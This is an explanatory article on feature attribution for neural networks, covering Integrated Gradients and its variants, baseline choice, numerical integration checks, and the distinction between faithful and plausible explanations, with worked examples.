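# Testing feature attributions for neural networks and comparing them between models

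## What a feature attribution is and the two questions asked of it

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, that measures how much each feature contributed to one output of a machine-learning model on one input. When a neural network labels a photograph "horse", the features are the pixels, and the attribution measures how much each pixel contributed to that label. The list can be drawn as a heatmap or saliency map, an image that is brighter where the numbers are larger. Feature attribution is a branch of explainable AI, which tries to make the behaviour of complex models understandable to people. A network's behaviour depends on many learned weights, and nobody can tell from them why it labelled a particular photograph "horse".

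Many users of attributions are looking for spurious cues. An image classifier can score well on its test set while relying on a cue that will fail elsewhere. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes one that recognised boats by the water and trains by the rails. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses and found from its heatmaps that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In their training pictures, which came from a search engine, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. Other users audit medical models. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* audits classifiers of tissue images. Scientists also use attributions to learn about the data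 itself. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* uses them to study what distinguishes one person's walk from another's.

### From a prediction to an attribution

Think of a trained network as a function that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features. A classifier computes one score per class, the class's logit, and a last step called the softmax turns the logits $S_1, S_2, \dots$ into probabilities that sum to one:

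$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k)}$$

An attribution divides up a single number, the explained output, which the user of the method has to choose. Usually it is the logit of one class. The probability of a class can rise merely because the other logits fall, which is why Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits when they generated images to represent a class. For example, if the only two classes are "horse" with logit 5 and "cow" with logit 3, the probability of "horse" is 0.88. If the cow logit falls to 1, that probability rises to 0.98 although the horse logit has not changed, so a pixel that only counts against "cow" would receive positive attribution for "horse". Practice varies, though, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define attribution for an output between 0 and 1. Below,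 $f(x)$ stands for the explained output, whichever it is.

The gradient of $f$ at $x$ is the list of partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$. Each one is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A single backward pass through the network, the same kind of computation used in training, computes all $d$ of them.

Attribution is easy for a linear model. If $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, feature $i$ adds $w_i x_i$ to the output. For example, if $f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$ and the input is $(2, 1)$, the first feature contributes 6, the second −2 and the constant 1, for an output of 5. These contributions are relative to an input of $(0, 0)$. Relative to $(1, 1)$, the features contribute 3 and 0, because the second feature has the same value in both inputs.

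A network is not linear, and the problem then has no unique answer. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out, there are $d$ unknown contributions and only one prediction to constrain them. Something else has to settle the division, namely a method and, for most methods, a baseline: a reference input such as a black image, against which the method measures each contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline by the way people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. So an attribution is a function of four things,

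$$a = A_m(f, x, x'),$$

where $f$ is the model (with its explained output), $x$ the input, $m$ the method and $x'$ the baseline. A few methods, the plain gradient among them, have no baseline.

The user of an attribution method also has to choose what counts as a feature. In a table, a feature is normally a column, such as income or age. In an image, it may be a pixel, one colour channel of a pixel, or a superpixel (a patch of similar neighbouring pixels). Simonyan and colleagues reduced three channels to one number per pixel by keeping the largest magnitude. In text, it is a word or a token, the word fragment that a language model processes. The network receives each token as a vector of numbers called an embedding, so a gradient method produces several numbers per token, which the user has to combine into one.

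### The main families of methods

The simplest method uses the unmodified gradient. Simonyan and colleagues approximated the network near the input by a linear model, whose coefficients are the gradient, and ranked pixels by the size of their coefficients. Multiplying each derivative by the feature's value gives gradient times input, which corresponds to $w_i x_i$ in a linear model.

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced Integrated Gradients (IG), which adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ instead of using only the gradient at $x$. Its attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

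Shapley-value methods use a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed the version called SHAP. It starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the features one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in the prediction, and averages these credits over all possible orders. The exact calculation takes on the order of $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features, so beyond about twenty features most versions estimate the values from samples.

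Occlusion covers part of an image with a replacement value, such as grey, and records how far the output falls. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it for image networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). In *RISE* (2018), Petsiuk, Das and Saenko repeatedly cover many random parts at once and give each pixel the average output over the masks that left it visible. Neither technique needs access to the model's internals.

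Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues, uses the output of a late convolutional layer, a stack of small grids that respond to different visual patterns. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the logit with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result (14 by 14 cells in some common networks) to the size of the image. The map is coarse, and its values do not sum to the output.

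Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network, splitting each unit's share among the units that fed it so that every layer has the same total. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) developed it for images in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions*. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies it to words, giving each word a number that is positive if the word supports a class and negative if it counts against it.

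### Why correct calculations disagree

These methods can give different answers even when applied correctly. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with input $(1, 1)$ and zero as both the baseline for IG and the replacement value for occlusion. IG gives each feature ½ because it divides the output between them. Occlusion gives each feature 1 because it measures how much the output drops when one feature is removed and the other is kept, and removing either one drops the output from 1 to 0.

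In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the same function as a running example and trace such disagreements to five choices that papers often leave unstated. The value function defines what the absence of a feature means. The reference is the point of comparison, the path is the route from the reference to the input, and the perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs a method uses. The conservation rule, in methods like LRP, determines what the backward pass preserves. Disagreement is also common in practice. They cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices.

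They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. The right-hand column below condenses their own example, IG on ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The checklist comes from two authors, and no community has adopted it as a standard.

| | What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model and explained output | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs; logit of the predicted class |
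| R2 | What counts as a feature; processing before display | Pixels |
| R3 | Baseline | Heavily blurred copy of the input |
| R4 | Meaning of a feature's absence | The feature takes its baseline value |
| R5 | Path or sampling scheme | Straight line, 200 steps |
| R6 | Axioms satisfied and not satisfied | Completeness and five others satisfied |
| R7 | Approximation error, samples, random seeds | Error below 1% against a 2,000-step run |
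| R8 | Randomization test | Map changes when the weights are randomized |
| R9 | Faithfulness score and stability score | Insertion 0.74; max-sensitivity 0.18 |
| R10 | Failure modes likely in this setting | Near-zero gradients; unnatural images along the path |

Items R1 to R5 specify what somebody computed, but not whether the result describes the model well. R8 and R9 cover that question.

### Does the method describe the model correctly?

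Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied LRP to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. The classifier was a Fisher-vector model, an older type that summarises an image by statistics of its small patches. For one horse picture, the heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, well away from the horse. That corner contained a source tag, a bit of text that appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The heatmap was therefore right about this classifier, and an outline of the horse would have been wrong, even though it would have looked more sensible.

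Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard names for the two qualities. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, for instance when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes an unfaithful explanation of it.

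Human approval therefore does not test whether an attribution is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg note that if people already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Comparing heatmaps with boxes that people have drawn around objects has the same problem. Petsiuk and colleagues imagine a network that recognises a car partly by the road. A heatmap that correctly highlights the road would score lower because the road is outside the box. An attribution can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust the model, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decides.

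That leaves tests on the model itself. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out early that when a map looks wrong in such a test, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the model, the attribution method or an artefact of the altered images. The source tag was easier to test than most cues because the suspected cue was a single object that could be cut out and pasted elsewhere. The problem is still open in late 2026. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because every test relies on a proxy with its own assumptions, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that existing criteria can rank the same explanations differently. An explanation simplifies the model and so must lose something, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed replacing a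 yes-or-no verdict with the question of how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs.

### Do two models use their inputs differently?

Here the method stays the same and the model changes. The models may differ in architecture or only in training regime, such as the loss, data augmentation or regularization. Lapuschkin and colleagues' horse experiment also made this kind of comparison. They ran a neural network alongside the Fisher-vector classifier. The network was accurate on horses too, and its LRP heatmaps were brightest on the horse and rider. Cutting the source tag out of the images supported the contrast, because it considerably weakened the Fisher-vector model's "horse" score and left the network's almost unchanged.

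Two models can give the same answers on a test set and still use different features of the input. The horse classifiers, for example, can agree on ordinary horse photographs but disagree on a Ferrari with a tag. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rely on an assumption that therefore needs care, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, a method that gives different maps for two models with the same predictions must be at fault.

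A visible difference between maps is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers heatmaps from two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, using only images that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favoured VGG-16, the workers' average with a sharpened form of Grad-CAM was 1.27, so they had picked out the more accurate network from the maps alone. But they judged how reasonable the maps looked, and a method that drew tidier outlines for VGG-16 for reasons unrelated to the network's decisions could have received the same ratings.

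## How Integrated Gradients computes an attribution

A feature's gradient at the input can differ a great deal from what the feature has contributed to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues show the problem on a network with one input and one ReLU, a unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore 0, so a gradient method assigns $x$ an attribution of 0, even though $x$ is the only feature and increasing it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. This flattening is called saturation. It also happens in image classifiers. Once an image contains plenty of evidence for a class, slightly more or less evidence hardly changes the score.

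IG avoids the problem by averaging gradients along the path from the baseline to the input. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

### The formula and why the attributions add up

For feature $i$ of an input $x$ with baseline $x'$, the attribution is

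$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is a point on the straight line from the baseline ($\alpha = 0$) to the input ($\alpha = 1$). If the baseline is a black image, $\alpha = 0.3$ gives the input image at 30% of its brightness. The partial derivative is the output's sensitivity to feature $i$ at that point, and the integral averages this sensitivity over the line. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is the feature's total change from baseline to input. A feature with the same value in both therefore gets an attribution of zero, whatever its role in the prediction.

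Completeness follows from the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at each point of the line. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the right side into the sum of the IG attributions and the left side into $g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$. This step requires $f$ to be continuous and its gradient to exist almost everywhere, which Sundararajan and colleagues say holds for networks made of ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling. They also advise choosing a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the attributions divide up the prediction itself rather than a difference between two predictions.

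### Computing the integral

For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ with input $(2, 3)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$, the points on the line are $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2 = 3\alpha$, which averages 1.5 over the line. Since $x_1$ changes by 2, its attribution is $1.5 \times 2 = 3$. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1 = 2\alpha$, which averages 1. Since $x_2$ changes by 3, its attribution is also 3. The attributions sum to 6, which equals $f(2, 3) - f(0, 0)$.

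For a real network nobody can solve the integral on paper, so software replaces it with an average over $m$ points. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into $m$ equal steps and take the gradient at the far end of each, at $\alpha = 1/m, 2/m, \dots, 1$. In the example each attribution is 6 times the average $\alpha$, so the effect of this choice is easy to see:

| Points used | Average α | Each feature | Sum |
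|---|---|---|---|
| Right endpoints, 4 steps | 0.625 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Right endpoints, 50 steps | 0.51 | 3.06 | 6.12 |
| Midpoints, 4 steps | 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Exact integral | 0.5 | 3 | 6 |

Right endpoints overshoot here because the gradient grows along the line and each step uses its largest value. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound for the mirror-image rule, which uses left endpoints. With equal steps, the error is at most about $1/(2m)$ times the average rate at which the integrand changes. In the example, the summed integrand is $12\alpha$, which changes at a rate of 12, so the bound is 1.5 for four steps and 0.12 for fifty, exactly matching the errors in the table. Doubling the number of steps halves the error. The largest errors come from stretches where the gradient changes quickly, so the paper's algorithm chooses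 its points to minimize the bound.

Midpoints are exact in the example only because the gradient changes at a constant rate. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which uses unequally spaced and unequally weighted points, is exact for any polynomial up to degree $2m - 1$ when it uses $m$ points. Most networks are not polynomials, but Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a polynomial network for graphs such as molecules in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*. It uses only additions, multiplications and squares. For a version with four blocks, eight points reduced the completeness error to the computer's rounding error. The network's accuracy was within one percentage point of a standard network's on all five test datasets. This approach requires choosing the architecture, so it can't be used on an existing ReLU network.

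### The completeness gap as an error check

The exact attributions must sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, so a user can measure the numerical error without knowing the true integral. The difference between the computed sum and $f(x) - f(x')$ is called the completeness gap. In the table, it is 1.5 for four steps and 0.12 for fifty. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of $f(x) - f(x')$, and they recommend checking the gap and adding steps if it is too large.

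The number of steps needed varies between models and between baselines. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network, which they describe as highly nonlinear. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of language models, used 512 points for 123 of its 128 baselines and 2,048 for the other five. This took 73,216 gradient evaluations, whereas using 2,048 points for every baseline would have taken 262,144. The study did not run the larger calculation, so the effect of using fewer points on accuracy is unknown.

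A large gap proves that the integration is poor, but a small gap doesn't prove that the individual attributions are accurate. Feng and colleagues show that the gap equals the integration error of the total, and errors in individual features can cancel within a total. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 2x_2 - x_2^2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$. The exact attributions are 1 and 1. Approximating the integrals with four right-endpoint steps gives 1.25 and 0.75. Both attributions are wrong by 25%, but their sum is exactly 2, so the gap is zero.

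A safer check is to repeat the calculation with many more steps and compare the individual attributions, or at least their ranking. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) does this for a related quantity, the contributions of 16,384 routes through a small image network. The total was within 1% of its target even at the smallest number of steps tried, but the researchers also compared the top-ranked routes with those from a 512-step run. At 64 steps, the overlap was above 0.9 for the vast majority of images.

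Even perfect integration shows only that the computer evaluated the formula correctly. A rule that gave the whole of $f(x) - f(x')$ to the top left pixel would also have no gap. Feng and colleagues caution that their own exact method does not guarantee that an explanation matches a known right answer.

### Choices that change the numbers

IG can explain a logit or a probability, and the results differ by more than a change of scale. With $P_c$ for the probability of class $c$ and $S_k$ for the logits, the gradient of the probability is

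$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i} \right)$$

This is close to zero when $P_c$ is close to 0, and also when $P_c$ is close to 1, because the two terms in the bracket then nearly cancel. Almost all the attribution therefore comes from the stretch of the line where the probability is rising. If that stretch is short, a coarse set of steps can miss most of it. The sum over $k$ also includes evidence against rival classes, as in the horse and cow example. Feng and colleagues use the logit, partly because the softmax is not a polynomial and would make their integration inexact. The completeness check has to use the same output as the attribution; otherwise it compares a sum of probability changes with a difference in logits.

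Attributions have signs, but many heatmaps discard them. Suppose the three colour channels of a pixel have attributions of 3, −2 and 0. Their sum, 1, is the pixel's net contribution. The sum of their absolute values, 5, measures how much the pixel matters in either direction. Only the signed sum preserves completeness. The same holds for text, where a token's attribution is the signed sum over the dimensions of its embedding, and for the graphs of Feng and colleagues, who sum the attributions of each node's features. Absolute values are reasonable for finding where the model is sensitive, but they cannot distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it.

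### The demonstrations of 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues tried IG on five networks. For GoogLeNet, an image classifier, they used a black baseline, summed the attributions over the colour channels and scaled the image's pixels by the result. They judged these maps better than maps of gradient times input at bringing out the distinctive features of each image. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, they kept the signs and coloured positive attributions green and negative ones red. The edges of lesions had positive attributions and the interiors had negative ones, a difference that a map of absolute values would have hidden. They took the pattern to mean that the network relies mainly on the boundary of a lesion.

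Another network sorted questions by the type of answer they call for. With all-zero embeddings as the baseline, IG highlighted "how many" and "total number" in questions with numeric answers. It also gave the name "charles" credit for a yes/no prediction because of an accidental pattern in the training data. In the translation network, IG attributed the German "und" mostly to the English "and".

These examples are persuasive mainly because the highlighted features are the ones a person would expect, which makes the attributions plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful to the model. The chemistry example is stronger evidence because an unexpected pattern in the attributions led the researchers to a real property of the model, which they could confirm without relying on IG. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein, several atoms received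 identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers inspected the architecture and found that this happened because the network did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so all atoms of the same type with the same numbers of bonds of each type contributed identically.

### Averaging over noise

IG maps of images often contain scattered bright pixels far from any object, and most later variants try to remove them. A variant can lose some of IG's guarantees in the process. Besides completeness, three matter here:

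- Dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- Symmetry: two interchangeable features get equal attributions if they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

SmoothGrad, from 2017, adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. Sarpong and Commey point out that the average of the signed gradients is the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at $x$ is the average of $f(x + \epsilon)$ over the noise. If the user takes absolute values before averaging, the map is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Smoothing by itself does not solve the saturation problem. In the ReLU example at $x = 2$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 practically never reaches the sloped region below $x = 1$, so the average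 gradient is still 0.

SmoothGrad can also use IG as its base method, averaging the IG attributions of many noisy copies of the input. The averaged attributions sum to the average of $f(x + \epsilon)$ over the noisy copies, minus $f(x')$, so they are complete for the smoothed output but not for $f(x)$. Dummy and implementation invariance still hold if the attributions are averaged with their signs. With 50 noisy copies and 200 steps each, one map takes 10,000 gradient evaluations.

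### Changing the path

A different remedy is to leave the straight line. For any smooth path $\gamma(\alpha)$ from the baseline to the input, the attribution becomes

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\, \frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

The attributions still sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, because the derivation of completeness uses only the endpoints, but each input's share depends on the path. In the example $f = x_1 x_2$, suppose $x_1$ first moves from 0 to 2 while $x_2$ stays at 0. The output does not change, so $x_1$ gets nothing. Then $x_2$ moves from 0 to 3 and gets all 6. In the opposite order $x_1$ gets all 6, and on the straight line each gets 3. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it is simple and symmetric.

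In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues traced part of the noise to the straight line itself. For one image, the output hardly changed over the last 70% of the line, yet the gradients there were still large. Such gradients point mostly across the line, so their contributions cancel in the total but remain in the attributions of individual pixels. The gradients at different points on the line were also similar, so the noise accumulated instead of averaging out.

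Guided IG, the method Kapishnikov and colleagues propose, chooses the path step by step. Among the features that have not yet reached their final value, each step moves only those with the smallest absolute derivatives (for example, the lowest 10%) towards the input. Features with large derivatives move later, when those derivatives may have shrunk. Guided IG still satisfies completeness, dummy and implementation invariance. It satisfies symmetry in a weaker sense, because it treats the symmetric features of the given model equally, whereas a path fixed in advance has to do so for every possible function, and only the straight line can. Kapishnikov and colleagues leave open whether the attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of their attributions.

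The shares can change drastically, though. On $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, the derivative with respect to $x_2$ becomes smaller than the one with respect to $x_1$ as soon as the path leaves the origin. The path therefore increases $x_2$ first, while $x_1$ is still almost 0, and $x_1$ gets the entire attribution of 6. The sum is correct, but few people would say that only $x_1$ contributed to the product.

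A path that strays far from the straight line can also pass through inputs unlike any training data. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore add optional anchors, which are points on the straight line that the path must pass through. They scored how well each map matched regions that people had marked, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for a perfect match. For an ImageNet classifier, the score rose from 0.655 with IG to 0.712 with Guided IG without anchors. For a retina model, the same change lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.619, but adding twenty anchors raised it to 0.863. A match with human markings does not establish faithfulness. Kapishnikov and colleagues also revealed only the highlighted regions to the ImageNet classifier and measured how quickly its confidence recovered. IG scored 0.499 on that test, while Guided IG scored 0.516 without anchors and 0.551 with forty.

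*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) changes both the path and the baseline. The user supplies a reference input from another class. Starting from the input being explained, gradient descent alters the features so that their representation in the network's second-to-last layer approaches that of the reference. The descent ends at the baseline, and the path follows the same route back to the input. The paper's toy example is $f = \max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$ at $(3, 3)$. On the straight line from $(0, 0)$, $x_1$ is always the larger argument, so IG gives $x_2$ no credit. IG² finds the baseline $(0, 1)$ and gives both features credit.

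IG² satisfies dummy, and it satisfies completeness relative to the baseline it constructs. Zhuo and Ge argue that it also satisfies versions of implementation invariance and symmetry that refer to the representation layer as well as the output. Two networks with identical outputs but different internal representations can therefore get different attributions under IG², which cannot happen under IG.

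### Changing the weights

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) keeps the straight line but weights its points unequally. In the simplest version the weight is $\alpha$, so gradients near the input count most. The attributions then sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output along the line, instead of $f(x) - f(x')$. In the product example each feature gets 2 and the sum is 4. The method still satisfies dummy, symmetry and implementation invariance. If the gradient noise at different points is independent, the weighting cuts the variance of the attributions to a third, but this assumption conflicts with the correlated gradients that Kapishnikov and colleagues observed. The attributions also shrink. For a linear model they fall to half, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58%, so the noise grows relative to the signal.

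A separate line of work reweights the features within each step. *IDGI* (2023) starts from the observation that every step of the numerical sum adds noise to the explanation, apart from any integration error. It computes the change in output over a step directly and divides it among the features in proportion to their squared gradients. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, replaced these proportions with a softmax. Their method, ERIG, gives feature $i$

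$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_i^{(k)} \big[ f(x^{(k)}) - f(x^{(k-1)}) \big], \qquad w_i^{(k)} = \frac{\exp\big( (g_i^{(k)})^2 / \tau \big)}{\sum_j \exp\big( (g_j^{(k)})^2 / \tau \big)}$$

where $x^{(0)}, \dots, x^{(K)}$ are points from the baseline to the input and $g_i^{(k)}$ is the derivative with respect to feature $i$ at point $k$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. A high temperature makes them nearly equal, which stops a single spike in the gradient from dominating the map but also blurs the difference between important and unimportant features. Myana and colleagues found $\tau = 3$ a good compromise for several networks.

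The weights at each step sum to one, and the changes in output add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so ERIG is complete with any number of steps, even one. Its completeness gap is therefore always zero and can no longer be used to check whether there are enough steps. ERIG still satisfies implementation invariance, because the formula uses only outputs and gradients, and it still satisfies symmetry on the straight line. It violates dummy, because a feature with a derivative of zero still gets a weight above zero. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ with $\tau = 3$, the unused feature $x_2$ gets 42% of the credit. In a large image, each unused pixel gets very little, but there may be many of them.

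ERIG's attributions also differ from the features' contributions in a linear model. For $f = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$ at $(2, 1)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the contributions are 6 and −2. ERIG gives 3.36 and 0.64, so $x_2$ gets positive credit even though it lowers the output. This happens because ERIG takes the sign from the change in total output, which all features share within a step.

ERIG nevertheless beat IG in 17 of 18 comparisons across six ImageNet networks on tests that remove or reveal the highlighted pixels. It performed about as well as IDGI and took roughly 25% more computing time per step than IG. Myana and colleagues also tried restoring each gradient's sign. Overlap between the maps and the objects then improved, from 0.12 to 0.18 on one vision transformer, but the score for revealing pixels fell from 0.69 to 0.41. The signed version also violates completeness. In the linear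 example, its attributions are 3.36 and −0.64, which sum to 2.73 instead of 4.

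## How the choice of baseline changes the result

Guided IG, ERIG and most other variants of IG change the path or the weights and leave the baseline to the user. The baseline can change an attribution just as much. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, the baseline $(0, 0)$ gave each feature 3. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, the points on the line are $(1 + \alpha, 3\alpha)$. The derivatives with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $3\alpha$ and $1 + \alpha$, and both average 1.5 along the line. Since $x_1$ changes by 1 and $x_2$ changes by 3, their attributions are 1.5 and 4.5. With the baseline $(2, 0)$, $x_1$ does not change, so its attribution is 0 and that of $x_2$ is 6. The attributions sum to 6 in all three cases because the output is 0 at each baseline.

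All three results are correct and satisfy completeness. They differ because an attribution explains the output relative to the output at the baseline. Relative to $(0, 0)$, both features had to rise to produce the output. Relative to $(2, 0)$, $x_1$ already had its value, so only $x_2$ had to change.

A baseline defines what it means for a feature to be absent. In the game theory behind IG and SHAP, a player either takes part or stays out. But a network needs a number for every feature, so the user has to choose which number represents absence. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined the implications of common choices in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes having to make this choice explicitly as a possible advantage of IG.

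### Why a feature at its baseline value gets nothing

IG's formula contains the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so any feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline gets zero attribution. With a black baseline, this happens to every black pixel. Sturmfels and colleagues noticed that their map for a photograph of a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale. A baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour.

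Suppose a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is 0. An all-zero baseline gives blood sugar an attribution of 0, even though such a reading would be fatal.

The same can happen with a cue that researchers plant on purpose. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits after painting a patch in the top left corner of every image, with a brightness of $255 \times y/9$ for the digit $y$. They removed the patch and confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. For the digit 0 the patch is black, so IG with a black baseline would assign the patch no attribution in any image of a 0.

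Features close to their baseline values also tend to get small attributions, because IG multiplies each feature's average gradient by its difference from the baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* applied IG to a model of the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that produce chaotic motion, with the system's average state as the baseline. When the system was near the centre of its range, all three variables appeared unimportant.

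### What the common image baselines assume

Sundararajan and colleagues chose a black baseline for images because a black image contains no objects and the network's output for it is close to zero. They noted that random noise also contains no objects, but that black may give cleaner maps of edges. Many image pipelines subtract the training set's average colour before the image reaches the network, so an array of zeros inserted after that step is a uniform grey image, not a black one.

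A blurred baseline keeps the input's rough layout and colours but removes fine detail, so the attribution measures what that detail adds. Blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so the pixel receives little attribution, which favours edges and textures over smooth surfaces.

A uniform noise baseline sets each pixel to a random value from the allowed range, on the assumption that an unknown pixel could have any value. Some pixels will match the input by chance and get almost no attribution, so the map has gaps that change from one draw to the next. The noise image is also out of distribution for most networks.

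Using the training-set mean as the baseline replaces an absent feature with its average value. The attribution then explains what makes this input unusual, which is often a sensible question to ask. But the average of many examples may not resemble any of them, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* points out that an average state of a physical system may never occur.

The farthest image, or maximum-distance baseline, sets each pixel to the end of its range farthest from its value in the input. Dark pixels become white and light pixels become black, so no pixel can match its baseline value. But this makes the baseline a crude negative of the input, so the object's outline may still be visible. Sturmfels and colleagues object that it does not represent missing information.

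### Averaging over training examples

Instead of one baseline, expected gradients, a method from Erion and colleagues, uses many examples drawn from a distribution $D$, normally the training data:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \right]$$

For each sample, the method draws a training example $x'$ and a random point on the line from $x'$ to the input, then multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the input and $x'$. The attribution is the average of these products. With this baseline, an absent feature is one whose value is unknown but whose usual variation is known.

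Expected gradients averages IG attributions over training examples used as baselines, which differs from using the average training example as a single baseline. Suppose the model is $x_1 x_2$ and the training set consists of $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$. For the input $(2, 3)$, IG gives 3 and 3 with the first example as the baseline and 0 and 2 with the second, so expected gradients gives 1.5 and 2.5. These sum to 4, which is the output of 6 minus the average training output of 2. The mean baseline $(1, 1)$ gives 2 and 3, which sum to 5.

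With expected gradients, black pixels can get credit, because most training images have some other colour in the same place. In the painted-digit experiment, the method highlighted the corner patch. But in a linear model with weights $w_i$, it gives each feature $w_i$ times the difference between $x_i$ and its training average, so a feature at its average still gets zero, whatever its weight.

Expected gradients also needs more samples than IG, since it averages over baselines as well as points on the line between the baseline and the input. Sturmfels and colleagues found that, with 500 samples for each method, the sum of the attributions had converged less well for expected gradients than for IG.

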